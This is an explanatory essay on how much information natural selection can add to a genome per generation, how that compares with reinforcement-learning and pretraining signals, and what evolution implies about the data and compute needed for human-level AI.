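### Counting survivors in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. Finding one square on a 64-square chessboard takes six yes-or-no questions, so the answer contains 6 bits.

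The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used family size to estimate how much information selection can supply per generation. Suppose two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, so that on average only 2 of the children reproduce. Getting from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection can supply at most log₂(16/2) = 3 bits per generation. For mammals he estimated roughly 1 bit, which corresponds to 2 out of 4 children reproducing.

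This limit applies to the whole species, so all genes under selection share it. If one mutation gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, an animal with only the first will often outbreed an animal with only the second. The weaker mutation then barely spreads, even though it is useful.

Suppose one individual in 16 carries a useful allele (a version of a gene), and eventually everyone does. Narrowing 16 possibilities to one provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. This idea is much older than Yudkowsky's essay. *Fruit of Preterition* traces the same quantity to J. B. S. Haldane, who calculated in 1957 how much reproduction a population must lose while an allele spreads. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, found that information accumulates in proportion to this loss. His usual value for the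 loss, 0.199 per generation, corresponds to about 0.29 bits. He estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first published under that title in 1995. The limit covers only information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later everyone has blue eyes, the species has gained 1 bit. In total, a species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the average number of offspring per pair, so Yudkowsky's family of 16 again gives 3 bits. Any one part of the body typically gains a small fraction of a bit, because all the parts share the total. Worden argued that the limit holds whether or not a species reproduces sexually.

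### Why sex might raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. He found that a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if mutation is its only source of variation, but on the order of √G bits if parents' genes also recombine, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is roughly 10,000 bits per generation.

In MacKay's model, a genome is a row of G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. The population starts with random genomes, so with 100 million sites an individual has 50 million good ones on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. In a bell curve, the average of the top half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so the survivors have on average about 4,000 more good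 sites than the population they came from.

Recombination lets this continue. Without it, each child is a near-copy of one parent, so good sites from different families can never end up in the same individual. After a few rounds of selection, everyone descends from the same few individuals, and only new mutations create differences. With recombination, children receive new mixtures of their parents' sites, which restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection gains thousands of sites again. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) likewise reports a gain per generation of √n for sexual populations, where n is the number of sites, and one unit for asexual ones.

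Yudkowsky found this effect by accident. He had argued that mutations limit how much useful DNA a species can keep. In mammals, copying errors damage about one base (one letter of DNA) in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. One bit of selection could then maintain only about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes. But when he simulated a sexually reproducing population, it kept far more, and he added a note to the essay withdrawing the calculation. The summary on the forum LessWrong explains the mistake. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average, the worse half of the population carries about √N more than the better half, so the death of one unfit individual removes many mutations.

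*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) makes such questions precise with a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies for many generations and then releasing them. Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The longest message Alice can reliably send measures how much information selection can hold in a genome. Watkins found that, for a mutation rate u, an asexual species can hold on the order of (log N)/u bits, where N is the population size. A sexual species can hold on the order of 1/u² bits if its genome is long and N is above about 1/(4u).

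That condition is hard for large animals to meet. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, it requires 25 million breeding individuals, but geneticists often estimate the long-term breeding population of human ancestors at around 10,000.

### Does MacKay's model resemble real animals?

In a 2022 paper, Worden disputes MacKay's result, objecting that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting and that genes do not contribute to fitness by simple addition. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so nobody could improve it by switching individual letters from bad to good in an arbitrary order. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are. An eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together.

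He also gives the example of a fish evolving a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and gives it 20% more offspring. The chance of getting all 40 bits right by luck is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages. Suppose there are ten stages of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. One individual in 16 has the right version for a given stage by chance. With a 2% advantage, that version takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, so ten stages take 1,300. That is 0.03 bits per generation, even without counting the time useful mutations take to appear. Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed up the spread of a trait.

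The example depends on the stages happening one after another. Suppose instead that a species has 1,000 separate traits, each with a better version that one individual in 16 carries and that gives a 2% advantage on its own. In a sexual species, all 1,000 can spread at the same time because recombination keeps bringing them together. By Worden's way of counting, the species gains 4,000 bits in 130 generations, or about 31 bits per generation. This does not require implausibly harsh selection, since even when the traits vary most, the standard deviation of fitness is only about a third of its average.

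So sex does raise the limit when many small improvements are useful independently, because selection in a sexual species can favour many of them at once, even when their effects multiply. Worden's objection is much stronger for improvements that work only together, and a new organ probably involves both kinds.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on how genes combine to produce fitness:

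ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

D measures how far selection has moved a population from where chance would have left it. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the distribution of outcomes if the same population evolved many times with selection and the distribution if it evolved many times with random breeding. ΔD is the increase in D in one generation. N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 for an asexual species and 2 for a sexual one in which selection acts on both parents, so kN is the number of times a parent is needed to produce the next generation.

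C is the cost of selection, meaning how unequally individuals reproduce:

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g (a particular set of genes), and w_g is that genotype's relative fitness, its expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population could be in. If everyone has the same fitness, C is zero. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In Yudkowsky's example, only one child in eight breeds, and those that do have a relative fitness of 8, so C is 3 bits.

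When fitness varies little, C is approximately V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance of relative fitness. A standard deviation of 20% gives V = 0.04 and C of about 0.03 bits. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) similarly treats variance in fitness as equivalent to the information a population gains about its environment.

The proof starts with the kN parents that must be chosen to produce the next generation. Selection shifts the odds of each choice by C bits, and because the choices are independent, together they carry kN × C bits. Some of that information affects only how the population reached its present state, so the state itself can hold less than the total but never more.

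The old limit was therefore C itself, and the new one is kN times as large. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden got the stricter result because their calculations left out chance. Kimura and Worden's limit does hold for very strong selection. If one individual in an asexual population of 1,024 carries a useful allele and only that individual breeds, the allele takes over in one generation. The gain is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, but the cost is also 10 bits. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per bit of cost, because most of the cost of strong selection goes into spreading an allele quickly, which adds nothing to the final result.

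Hledík and colleagues simulated weak selection on 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, starting from random genomes. Selection eventually kept the better version at about two-thirds of the sites, so no single site was reliable, and each held only 0.088 bits. Together the sites held 88 bits, and holding them took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

The same arithmetic helps with Worden's complaint about MacKay's definition. If each of L sites is good with probability p, and p is close to ½, Watkins's formula gives a total of about (2/ln 2) × L × (p − ½)² bits. In MacKay's first generation, 4,000 extra good sites out of 100 million raise p from 0.5 to 0.50004, which is only about half a bit of information, so Worden was right that counting good sites is not the same as measuring information. But the information grows with the square of the shift in p. After ten generations of thorough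 mixing it is about 46 bits, several times the ten bits that one bit per generation would allow, and once every site is good it is 100 million bits.

For a population of 10,000 in which half the individuals breed, the general bound is 2 × 10,000 × 1 = 20,000 bits per generation. MacKay's rate is therefore possible in principle at that size, but not in a population of 1,000, where the bound is 2,000 bits.

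These comparisons depend on definitions that researchers still dispute. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, based on how short a description of an organism could be if the reader already knew which traits raise fitness.

### What the rate means for human evolution

The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly 6 million years ago, which is 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Both the date and the generation length are uncertain. *Generation Length* gives 24.6 years for chimpanzees but reports estimates of the split from 4 to 8 million years ago, and *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* uses 350,000 generations. The choice of speed limit matters far more than this uncertainty.

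| Information gained per generation | Where the figure comes from | Gain in 240,000 generations | Generations needed for 100 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | The older limit, for mammals | 30 kilobytes | 100 million |
| 600 bits | Hledík and colleagues' bound, with N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03 | 18 megabytes | 170,000 |
| 10,000 bits | MacKay's √G, with 100 million sites | All 100 million sites, or 12.5 megabytes | 10,000 |

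At one bit per generation, everything selection has added since the split would fit in 30 kilobytes. At MacKay's rate, selection could specify 100 million sites in about 250,000 years, or 10,000 generations. His model takes closer to 20,000 generations because the gains shrink as bad sites become rare, but that hardly changes the comparison.

The higher figures are upper limits, and human evolution probably stayed well below them. Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could have written 10% of the human genome in a million generations at 600 bits per generation, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. Some genes are under strong selection, which is inefficient, and selection may reverse its earlier effects when the environment changes. Much selection only removes new harmful mutations. Yudkowsky withdrew his own calculation but still thought that about one bit per generation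 fitted the observed pace of evolution well.

A mathematical argument can therefore no longer show that selection added only kilobytes to the human genome, but there is no good evidence that it added megabytes either. Worden also infers that human brains contain very little design that other primates' brains lack, but this follows only if his limit is right.

### Fitness, reward and prediction as training signals

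Developers face a similar question about AI training, because some signals teach a model much more per example than others do. Patel writes the relation in *bits per sample* as

bits/FLOP = samples/FLOP × bits/sample.

A signal can be poor because each sample takes a lot of computation, because each sample carries little information, or both. Pretraining provides a signal at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before a verifier reports whether the answer was right.

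In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a token contains. He puts GPT-4 at about a trillion weights, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and its training text at about 10¹³ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token, roughly what a model would need if it learned everything it could from the text. At that rate, predicting a 20,000-token document gives a model about 60,000 bits of feedback, while a pass-or-fail score for an attempt of the same length gives at most 1 bit.

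| | Fitness | Pass-or-fail reward | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Number of surviving offspring | Right or wrong | The actual next token |
| How often it arrives | Once per lifetime | Once per attempt | At every token |
| How the learner changes | Random mutation and recombination, then selection | A gradient for every weight, scaled by one score | A gradient for every weight, from the error at each token |

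The last row may matter as much as the number of bits. A gradient shows which way to change each of the model's weights to reduce the error. Selection provides no such direction. It can act on a mutation only after the mutation has appeared in some animal, and the mutation's effect is mixed up with the effects of all that animal's other genes. Reinforcement learning lies in between, since the algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, but bases it on one score for thousands of choices, most of which had little to do with the result.

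A pass-or-fail reward usually carries less than one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which equals 1 bit only when p is a half. At one success in 50 attempts it is 0.14 bits, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002. But a success is more informative when it is rare. The researcher Rishabh Agarwal, in a discussion collected in *sft v rl* (2025), points out that a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a one-in-ten success. By the formula −log₂ p, they are worth about 20 bits and 3.3 bits. Susan Zhang adds in the same discussion that the one-bit limit comes from giving a single score at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps would supply more.

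Reinforcement learning still works very well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this as a puzzle, because RL may receive many orders of magnitude fewer bits per sample than pretraining. Part of the explanation is probably that a pretrained model can already attempt a problem in many ways, so the reward does not have to teach the whole skill. Picking the best of 1,000 ways takes only about 10 bits in principle. A low rate of information can therefore change behaviour a lot when it selects among abilities the learner already has.

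Evolution and reinforcement learning both make up for a weak signal by running many attempts. The kN in Hledík and colleagues' bound is the number of choices of parents, which correspond to attempts at a task in reinforcement learning. But evolution's attempts are so slow that, even at 600 bits per generation, a human population gains only as much information in 25 years as a language model gets from about 200 tokens of text. The bits are not equally useful, because every bit that selection adds concerns survival or reproduction, while many of the bits in a web page concern spelling or an author's choice of words.

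### Was evolution slow because its signal was weak?

A search that learns at most a few hundred bits every 25 years, and perhaps only one bit, would take a very long time to design anything complicated. The billions of years that evolution took are therefore a poor guide to how long a search with better feedback would need.

The weak signal was only one cause of delay. Useful mutations have to appear before selection can favour them, and a population may wait many generations for one. We also have no reason to think that selection favoured better general learning during most of life's history, since bacteria and plants do well without brains.

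AI developers can't necessarily use all of pretraining's feedback to search for better learning algorithms. The gradient shows how to change a model's weights so that it predicts the next token better, but not how to change the learning algorithm so that the next model needs less data. To find that out, a researcher usually has to train a model with the new algorithm and see how well it does. This feedback is much closer to fitness than to prediction, because it gives one result at the end of an expensive trial. Researchers still have large advantages over evolution. They can try a new algorithm on a small model in a few hours, look at the errors as well as the final score, and change several things on purpose instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

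## Did evolution supply knowledge or a way of learning?

Counting a person's training data only from birth may leave out most of it. The blogger dynomight argues that human intelligence rests on billions of years of evolution, which took an enormous amount of data and compute. If so, developers may need a comparable amount to reproduce that intelligence.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, applies the same idea to language models. He thinks pretraining corresponds to evolution, which compressed our ancestors' experience into DNA, and that in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its input, corresponds to human learning. If so, a model's trillions of training tokens should be compared with our ancestors' experience rather than with the 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood.

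### How much a genome can hold

The usual reply is that human DNA is too small to contain anything like a trained model. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, or 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

Patel gives the reply in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. His figure for the genome, 3 gigabytes, is four times too high, apparently because it allows a whole byte for each base pair, but correcting it strengthens his argument. He estimates that a leading model has 5 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, nearly 7,000 times the capacity of the genome.

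Only 1 to 2% of the genome, or about 7 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. Some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active, so the useful part is larger, but it has to describe the whole body, not just the brain. Even if the whole genome stored weights at four bits each, it would hold only 1.5 billion of them, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did a similar calculation for the brain in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete list of the connections would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times what the genome could hold.

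A small enough animal can inherit its exact wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which neuron connects to which needs only about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million bits. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

These calculations show that babies don't inherit a trained network the way a developer copies a file of weights. This seriously weakens Buckman's analogy, because pretraining produces terabytes of weights, while billions of years of evolution produced less than a gigabyte. However much our ancestors saw and heard, selection probably added no more than a few hundred bits to human DNA per generation.

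People could still inherit knowledge in a more compact form. But Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that genes do not vary with the language people speak, so any inherited knowledge of language would have to suit all languages equally well.

### What the genome might specify

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code an engineer writes to train an agent to play *Pac-Man*. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training the agent, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained agent. Training code can be very short even when the model is huge, because the weights are learned from the data. If Byrnes is right, a person's training data are only one lifetime's experience, and people need so little because they have a good learning algorithm.

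Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks the most valuable part of that code may be the training objectives. Pretraining has only one, predicting the next token. Marblestone told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that evolution may have written many specialised objectives for different parts of the brain at different stages of development, which would in effect form a curriculum.

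Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses Byrnes's theory to explain how this could work. The brain has a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which can do little at birth. It also has a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly hard-wired and produces the rewards. An animal couldn't learn from its own fitness, because that signal would arrive only after it had died or failed to breed. Rewards for food, warmth, play and company arrive early enough to learn from and are far more numerous.

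Such rewards can be crude and still teach sophisticated things. A small, dark object moving quickly towards a person's body triggers an inborn flinch. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows, and eventually just hearing "there's a spider on your back" causes alarm. The genome only has to specify the trigger, because the person learns the concept of a spider from experience.

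Rewards of this kind would need little space. Patel suggests that each might take one line of code and that evolution could have produced a thousand of them. At 100 characters a line, that is 100 kilobytes, less than 1/7,000 of the genome.

The evidence for Marblestone's view comes partly from cell types. When Fei Chen's team catalogued the cell types of the mouse brain in 2023, an unusually large share were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put most of its detail into the steering subsystem, whereas the cortex repeats much the same design throughout. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which trains a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches an older bird's song.

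That is reasonable evidence that animals have many inborn teaching signals, but much weaker evidence that these signals explain why people need so little data. The hypothalamus also controls hunger, body temperature and hormones, and would probably need many kinds of cell even if it sent the cortex no teaching signals. Mice have an elaborate steering subsystem too, but they don't learn to talk. Marblestone thinks a fairly small number of genetic changes, giving people more cortex and different social instincts, could account for the difference. He says the details of the theory are far from validated.

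Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inborn brain structure rather than clever learning. In his account, the genome contains rules for wiring the brain that let an animal do some things immediately and learn others very quickly. These rules can be much shorter than the wiring they produce. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

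Inborn wiring and learning often work together. Rats have place cells, neurons that are active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time pups explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make one is inborn, but the map's content depends on where the pups go.

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that shapes the learner through slow search, and an animal's own learning as the inner loop. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same model to several other systems, including companies, where bankruptcy is the slow outer signal. Training an AI model from random weights has to do the work of both loops. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

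### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador and his colleagues have tested whether a short set of wiring rules can encode a skill. Their paper *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses two neural networks. A large one does a task, such as reading handwritten digits, and a much smaller one, representing the genome, generates the large network's weights.

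In the digit experiment, every neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Growing nerve fibres find their targets in a loosely similar way, using chemical markers on cell surfaces. The small network has far fewer weights than the large one, so it cannot memorise every connection and has to find regularities.

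Training goes in rounds. The large network starts with random weights and learns from 10,000 images. The small network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can. The weights it generates replace the large network's own, and the large network learns from more images. After 500 rounds, the team generated the large network's weights one last time and tested it without further training.

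| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photos of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and cars | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A random network scores about 10% on each of these tasks. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to 10%, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections.

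The method also worked for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network with 3.3 million weights played its first game almost as well as a fully trained network, even when it was specified by fewer than 1,000 numbers. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving, such as tumbling or sliding on the back. The compressed network, only 4.9 times smaller than the original, ran normally from the start. When the team raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted much faster than the uncompressed one, which first had to unlearn its odd movements.

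The most important result for the dispute about data is that compression didn't make networks learn faster. On the photo task, a compressed network started with a higher score, then followed the same learning curve as a random network that had reached that score through training. The small genome saved it some training, but it needed as much data as a random network to improve from there.

Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A network with inherited skill at digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than a randomly initialised one. But inherited skill with photos cut the time needed to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Inheriting through the genome worked as well as copying the whole trained network, although the genome was 92 times smaller. The benefit came from the first layers, which detect simple features that many images share. Transferring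 only the last two layers made learning slower.

Other researchers have put different things into the small genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores probabilities for each weight instead of fixed values. The genome in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) holds rules for how connections change with experience, so it passes on a way of learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), which used recurrent networks, also concludes that even strict compression need not impair performance. Both skills and learning rules can therefore fit in a small genome, so we cannot infer from the size of the human genome which of them evolution supplied.

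The experiments are a long way from biology, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. Their small network learns directly from the weights that the large one acquired in training, but animals have no way to write what they learn into their DNA. The compression is also modest compared with the brain's, which would have to be around 600,000-fold. The team argues that much larger networks might compress far better, because the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. With 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, each neuron's label needs only 37 binary digits. But labels are only the minimum, and nobody knows how many rules it takes to wire a brain.

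### Burrows and mathematics

Animals inherit some specific skills. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. The best evidence comes from deer mice, because it rules out teaching. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading out to sea.

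People's ability to learn mathematics is evidence that evolution supplied a general way of learning. People have been writing for about 5,000 years, or 200 generations. Even if selection had added 600 bits per generation, all for reading and algebra, the total would be 15 kilobytes, and for most of that time very few people could read. The genome cannot contain solutions to problems that our ancestors never faced, so people must learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

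Those abilities could still include much inborn knowledge, such as a sense of space that also helps with geometry. Zador quotes the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of experience with seeing and moving. Language models pass exams while robots struggle with open-ended jobs, roughly as Moravec's view would predict. But developers also have far more text than recordings of robots at work, so a shortage of training data explains the same pattern.

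Children can learn mathematics from so few examples partly because of culture. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the breadth of human abilities comes from generations of people improving the "training data" they hand on. No child has to invent algebra, because each one receives a short, carefully chosen selection of what earlier people discovered.

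Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in the time that natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, he calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The exact figure means little, because a change in one person's brain and a generation of selection are not comparable units. His broader point that culture advances much faster than genes is more convincing, since people have acquired physics and medicine without much change to their brains.

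The helplessness of newborn babies is another reason to think that people mainly inherit a way of learning. Zador imagines two species that reach the same adult ability, one born with 98% of it and the other with 50%. Other things being equal, the first species would outcompete the second. But human babies are among the most helpless newborns, and people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Shuvaev and colleagues' networks showed the opposite pattern, starting well and then learning at the ordinary speed. Helplessness is not conclusive evidence, because some inborn abilities could mature on a schedule years after birth.

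If people inherit an exceptional learning algorithm, nobody has identified it. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that researchers have been proposing brain-like learning rules since 1949, and that none has done better than backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient in AI training. Human brains also look increasingly like scaled-up primate brains, with no obvious major invention of their own.

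Gwern proposes instead that a brain is extremely large for the amount of data it receives, and that such a network, given the right kind of training, finds solutions that generalise unusually well. He calls this speculative. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts little such gain from size alone, but it may not apply to the different kind of training that Gwern proposes.

### A short design can be hard to find

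The genome's size doesn't show how hard its contents were to discover. A 40-bit password fits in five bytes, but guessing it can take up to 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about a trillion. A reader of dynomight's blog made the same point about intelligence, arguing that the algorithm for learning is probably short but took enormous amounts of data and computation to find. Dynomight largely agreed.

The small size of the genome is a good argument against the claim that people inherit trained weights, but not against the claim that copying the human way of learning will take a lot of resources. Evolution might have used vast amounts of data to find something very small.

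The length of the password isn't the only thing that matters. If a fraction *f* of all possible passwords opens the lock, a person guessing at random needs about

1/*f*

attempts on average. With 1,000 working passwords instead of one, the trillion attempts become about a billion. Feedback helps even more. If a light came on whenever a digit was right, the guesser could settle the digits one at a time, and 40 attempts would be enough.

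Feedback also makes it possible to find a large amount of information quickly. Developers find the terabytes of weights in a leading model in a few months because every token of text provides a gradient for every weight. Whether another search for a human-like learner would take a lot of compute therefore depends on how many different designs would work and whether a partly successful design shows that the search is on the right track, and nobody knows either.

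The total amount of selection in evolution is a poor guide to what building an agent requires, because much of the genome, as Marblestone points out, serves needs people share with yeast, such as getting energy and recycling waste. Dynomight also wonders whether evolution selected very hard for intelligence. If it didn't, the human strategy might not be very complicated.

Once someone has found a five-byte password, anyone can copy it. Biologists have already read the human genome, and anyone can download it, but so far this has been little help to AI developers. DNA works only inside living cells, which follow its instructions to grow a brain over many years. Similarly, a few hundred lines of training code are enough only because large software libraries interpret them. To copy the human learning algorithm from the genome, researchers would have to understand what the DNA's instructions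 do.

### Can engineers skip the search?

Byrnes argues that nobody needs to repeat evolution's search, because people can design learning algorithms directly. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding thousands of designs and keeping the ones that flew best. Byrnes expects engineers to build human-level AI in the same way.

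He also argues that automated search works best for a program that takes little compute to run, so that a computer can try it millions of times, and is too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photos. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because one trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind it are simple. One principle he gives is that things a learner has seen before are likely to turn up again.

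Byrnes wrote this when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and he discussed it as a possible exception. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its input, an ability that nobody designed. Gradient descent, the automated adjustment of weights, produced it as a by-product of training the model to predict text. Byrnes did not think this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence on its own. But models have become much better at it since, which weakens his claim that people have to invent learning algorithms themselves.

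Marblestone's theory makes direct design look harder. If human efficiency depends on thousands of specific rewards that evolution tuned, those rewards may not follow from a few simple principles. Byrnes doesn't think engineers need to copy most of them, since an AI system has no heart rate to regulate and no use for a fear of spiders. Engineers could write their own rewards and improve them by trial and error. Leaving out the evolved rewards is plausible for heart rate and fear of spiders, but less so for the social instincts that may make children such good pupils.

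If good learning algorithms are simple, why did evolution take billions of years to produce a technological civilisation? Byrnes replies that a capable algorithm also needs suitable rewards, a large enough brain and the right surroundings, including a culture full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared them. AI developers don't face that problem, because their systems can start with what people have already written down.

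He also argues that engineers haven't yet built such a learner because the necessary inventions are missing, just as nobody had GPT-3 in 2015 because nobody had invented the transformer. He expects later inventions to improve on the transformer. That may well be right, but it doesn't show how many more inventions are needed.

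## Does evolution show that general agents are easy to find?

Byrnes expects engineers to do without evolution's search. Other writers find the search encouraging, because a process with no foresight produced human intelligence. Hans Moravec, for example, compared the case to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found two different arguments in this reasoning.

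### Two arguments from evolution

They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

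"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs a reason to trust engineers that doesn't come from evolution. But someone who trusts engineers enough to expect them to solve even problems that natural selection would almost never solve doesn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

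The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but relies on an enormous amount of computation instead of ingenuity, so engineers would need little understanding of how intelligence works. A genetic algorithm is a program that tests a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. If computers soon become fast enough to repeat all the selection in our evolutionary past within a human timescale, then running a genetic algorithm on them should produce intelligence again.

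### What a rerun would cost

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that amount by counting neurons, because testing the candidates is usually the part of a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation, and testing an animal's intelligence means running its brain.

Insects have most of the neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Allowing another factor of ten for birds, mammals, small sea creatures and the rest gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

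Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life, so the computer needs a speed of

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c FLOP per second,

where c is the cost of simulating one neuron in real time. That cost depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knows.

| Neuron model | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model that treats groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
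| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end looks like a mistake, because their inputs multiply to 10³⁴. Reaching 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP per second. Perhaps they removed the last three factors of ten twice.

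The correction supports their conclusion that even a century of improvement in computers would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and they assumed that computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would almost exactly reach 10³¹. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

Ajeya Cotra made another estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She assumed the average ancestor since the first neurons was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, their nervous systems performed 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

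*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) checks Cotra's figure against the energy Earth has received from the Sun. If living things turned that energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does, they could have performed at most about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra's figure may therefore be five times too high, a small difference for estimates this rough.

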